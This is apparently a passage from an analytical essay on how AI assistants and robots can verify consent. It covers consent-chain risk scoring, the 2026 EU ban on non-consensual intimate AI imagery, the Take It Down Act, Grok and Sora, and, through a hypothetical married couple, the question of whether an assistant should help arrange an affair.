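*When Exceptions are the Norm* also sorts the cues people give into those that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for now ("not yet"), revoke it or attach a condition. A diner might accept more wine "only if it is a 1991 Argentinian Malbec". "No" denies consent if the person has not agreed before, but revokes it if they have. This is another reason to keep a dated record of what Ben said.

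The paper suggests using explicit rules that link cues to behaviour, because statistical language processing alone may not capture what an indirect remark does in its context. Large language models interpret such remarks far better than 2019 systems did, but interpreting "have fun with Carl" correctly does not help if Ana never mentions that Ben said it. The paper contains no experiments, and it leaves open whether a robot that cannot establish actual consent should ask or settle for apparent consent.

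Lintvedt (2022), in *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, asks three questions about any consent: "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" In a later book chapter, *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), Lintvedt doubts that robots can often obtain valid consent. Lintvedt argues that researchers use "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and concentrate on personal information, although a robot also intrudes on people physically. AI-driven robots may also be too complex for people to understand what they are agreeing to. Even when a user answers yes or no, the answer may be neither informed nor free.

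The argument about complexity applies to the machine that checks Ben's agreement with Ana, though not directly to the agreement itself, since Ben knows what sex is and who Carl is. An assistant looking for evidence might search Ben's messages or listen to conversations at home. Ben would have to consent to that too, and he may not understand what the software can infer from years of messages.

### Consent that passes through several machines

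An assistant may also learn of Ben's consent from other software. Haklidir studies robots that hand tasks to one another and uses "consent chain degradation" to describe how permission can become less specific, older and further from the context in which the person gave it with each handover. In one scenario, a resident tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot and tells it to have a third dispose of expired items. Each step is a reasonable interpretation of the one before, but most people would not think that tidying includes throwing out their property.

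Haklidir proposes a risk score between 0 and 1:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

IR measures how irreversible the action is, Δt is the time since the person consented, D is the length of the chain, and A measures how ambiguous the original permission was. Each has a value between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. If Γ exceeds a threshold, the system has to ask again or involve a human.

In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse. Three hours later, the third robot in the chain is about to give the patient oral medication. The weights are 0.4 for irreversibility and 0.2 for each of the others:

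| Term | Medication | Moving a pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility (× 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Time since consent (× 0.2) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Length of the chain (× 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ambiguity (× 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Γ | 0.495 | 0.215 |

The threshold is 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient again before giving the medication but may move the pillow. The score measures risk, not the probability that the patient consented. It can also stay below the threshold when a mistake would be grave. With these weights, the first robot in a chain could carry out a completely irreversible act on recent, unambiguous consent, because the score would be 0.44. Haklidir covers such cases with a separate rule that irreversible actions always require new consent directly from the person.

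The framework could be adapted to Ben's agreement, although Haklidir does not consider marriage. Suppose that Ben tells his assistant that Ana may see Carl on four nights while he is in Lisbon. His assistant tells hers that Ben has agreed to Carl, and hers requests a room for ten nights, including the original four. Haklidir measures this kind of expansion as the share of the final permission that lies outside the original one:

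1 − 4/10 = 0.6

A simple precaution is to pass on Ben's exact words and their date instead of a summary. Haklidir's design also keeps a record of every handover, with its time and context, so that an auditor could find the step where four nights became ten.

The framework is conceptual, and Haklidir has not tested it. It assumes that the person freely gave the first consent, so it cannot detect coercion. If a robot merely inferred that consent from someone's behaviour, every later permission depends on something nobody verified. Haklidir calls this failure consent "fabrication". The framework also does not yet model withdrawal of consent.

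### A consent rule that deployed systems must follow

Makers of image generators already face a rule about sex that depends on consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a prohibition to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The prohibition covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that use.

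This resembles Ben's case because the person whose consent matters takes no part in the act. A user uploads a photo, the system alters it, and the person in the photo may never find out. The next clause of the regulation bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent, so legislators used both kinds of rule.

The regulation does not require every image generator to verify consent. It treats three groups differently:

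- A provider whose system is meant to produce intimate images needs the consent of the people depicted. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the law, states that such systems should come with a way to collect and demonstrate that consent reliably.
- A provider of another system breaks the rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards listed include filters and training the model to refuse. They can work without any information about consent.
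- Someone who uses a system breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making such material, so accidental results do not count.

The regulation also allows doctors to use such systems to diagnose and treat a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency. This is close to presumed consent.

The EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to monitor compliance.

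People also disagree about who should have the burden of proof. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports researcher Silvia Semenzin's view that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent. Otherwise victims have to prove that they never agreed, which is hard because not agreeing usually leaves no record.

#### Grok

The ban followed a scandal early in 2026 over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users had it alter photos of real people to show them in underwear or swimwear, and UA.News mentions fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. In January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. X did not add a way to check consent, so the account would also refuse a woman who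 wanted such a picture of herself.

The new EU rule is narrower than that block. It exempts realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they show no intimate parts or explicit activity, so many bikini images would probably be legal under it.

#### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became US federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It defines consent as an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. Agreeing to the creation of an intimate image does not by itself establish consent to its publication. Ben's consent is limited in the same way when he agrees to dinner but not to sex.

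Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted must sign the request, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The person does not have to prove this, and the platform does not have to investigate it before removing the image. The procedure is quick, but it helps only people who know that an image exists, and a false request can get a lawful image removed.

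Removal also comes after the images are published. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, considers removal far from sufficient, according to Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026). The EU ban is meant to stop the images from being made.

#### Permission to use a likeness

OpenAI's Sora app, a video generator launched in September 2025, came closest to checking consent directly. Users recorded their face and voice to verify their identity, then chose who could put them in videos, and they could later withdraw that permission. The app therefore held a record of consent that the people depicted controlled. It barred sexual content even with permission. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

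| Rule or system | Who has to show what | What counts as proof | Check consent or refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban, systems meant for intimate images | The provider should be able to demonstrate consent | Explicit consent from the person depicted | Check |
| EU ban, other image generators | The provider must have adequate safeguards | Evidence that the safeguards work | Usually refuse |
| Take It Down Act, removal | The person depicted must state that there was no consent | A signed request | Neither: remove on request |
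| Grok after January 2026 | Nobody | No proof is accepted | Refuse |
| Sora, ordinary videos | The person depicted must give permission | A recording and a privacy setting | Check |
| Sora, sexual videos | Nobody | No proof is accepted | Refuse |

The threshold calculation helps explain why companies prefer to refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of requests for sexual images of real people come with consent, and that wrongly allowing a request is still nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one. To justify allowing a request, the evidence would have to be 171 times as likely with consent as without it. If everyone who has consent ticks a box marked "I have permission", but so do 90% of those who don't, the tick is only about 1.1 times as likely with consent. Refusing everyone also does little harm to most users, who can do without such images.

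### Why the same methods fit adultery badly

Refusing the whole category is less attractive for adultery. An assistant that refuses to help with any extramarital sex in effect applies the rule that ignores consent. The assistant also can't tell from a hotel booking for two whether the guests are lovers, colleagues or siblings, so it could refuse only those who explain. Ana would soon learn not to explain, and the refusals would fall mostly on people who are open about what they do, many of whom may have their spouse's consent.

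Checking consent is harder too. An image generator can compare the face in a photo with a recording of the person who claims to have agreed. Ben does not appear in the hotel booking, and there is no register of what spouses allow each other. Creating one would require couples to tell a company or the state about their sex lives. A leak could expose Ana, Ben and Carl to blackmail, or to prosecution where adultery is a crime. A register could also mislead the machine, because Ben might have agreed under pressure or changed his mind without updating the entry.

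A voluntary system would need less information. For example, Ben could store a permission on Ana's phone that he can revoke, and the assistant could check only whether it is valid for the date in question. Suppose that 10% of couples who agree to affairs use such permissions, and that 0.1% of people without consent fake one. A permission on the phone then raises p from 0.3 to about 0.98. Its absence lowers p only to 0.28, because most couples with an agreement don't use the system. The assistant should therefore not treat a missing permission as a refusal by Ben.

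A machine could instead act on objections, as in the removal procedure of the Take It Down Act. Ben could tell a household assistant that he does not agree to any affairs, and it would then refuse to help Ana with them. The assistant would not have to search anyone's messages. But Ben would have to think of objecting in advance, and his objection wouldn't affect an assistant that only Ana uses.

Semenzin's argument about proof is also somewhat persuasive here. Ana can keep a message in which Ben agrees, but Ben cannot easily prove that he never did, so it is reasonable to expect evidence from Ana if she wants others to accept that he released her. But that does not give a hotel booking company good reason to demand it. Receptionists do not ask married guests for a letter from their spouse, and most people would find the request offensive.

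An assistant can handle some requests without knowing whether Ben consented. If Ana asks it to tell Ben that she was at a work dinner, it can already tell from the room booking that the message is false. Even if Ben agreed to the affair, he probably did not agree to be lied to about it, unless he had asked Ana for a cover story. A builder could therefore let the assistant book the room without asking about the marriage, but have it refuse to send the lie.
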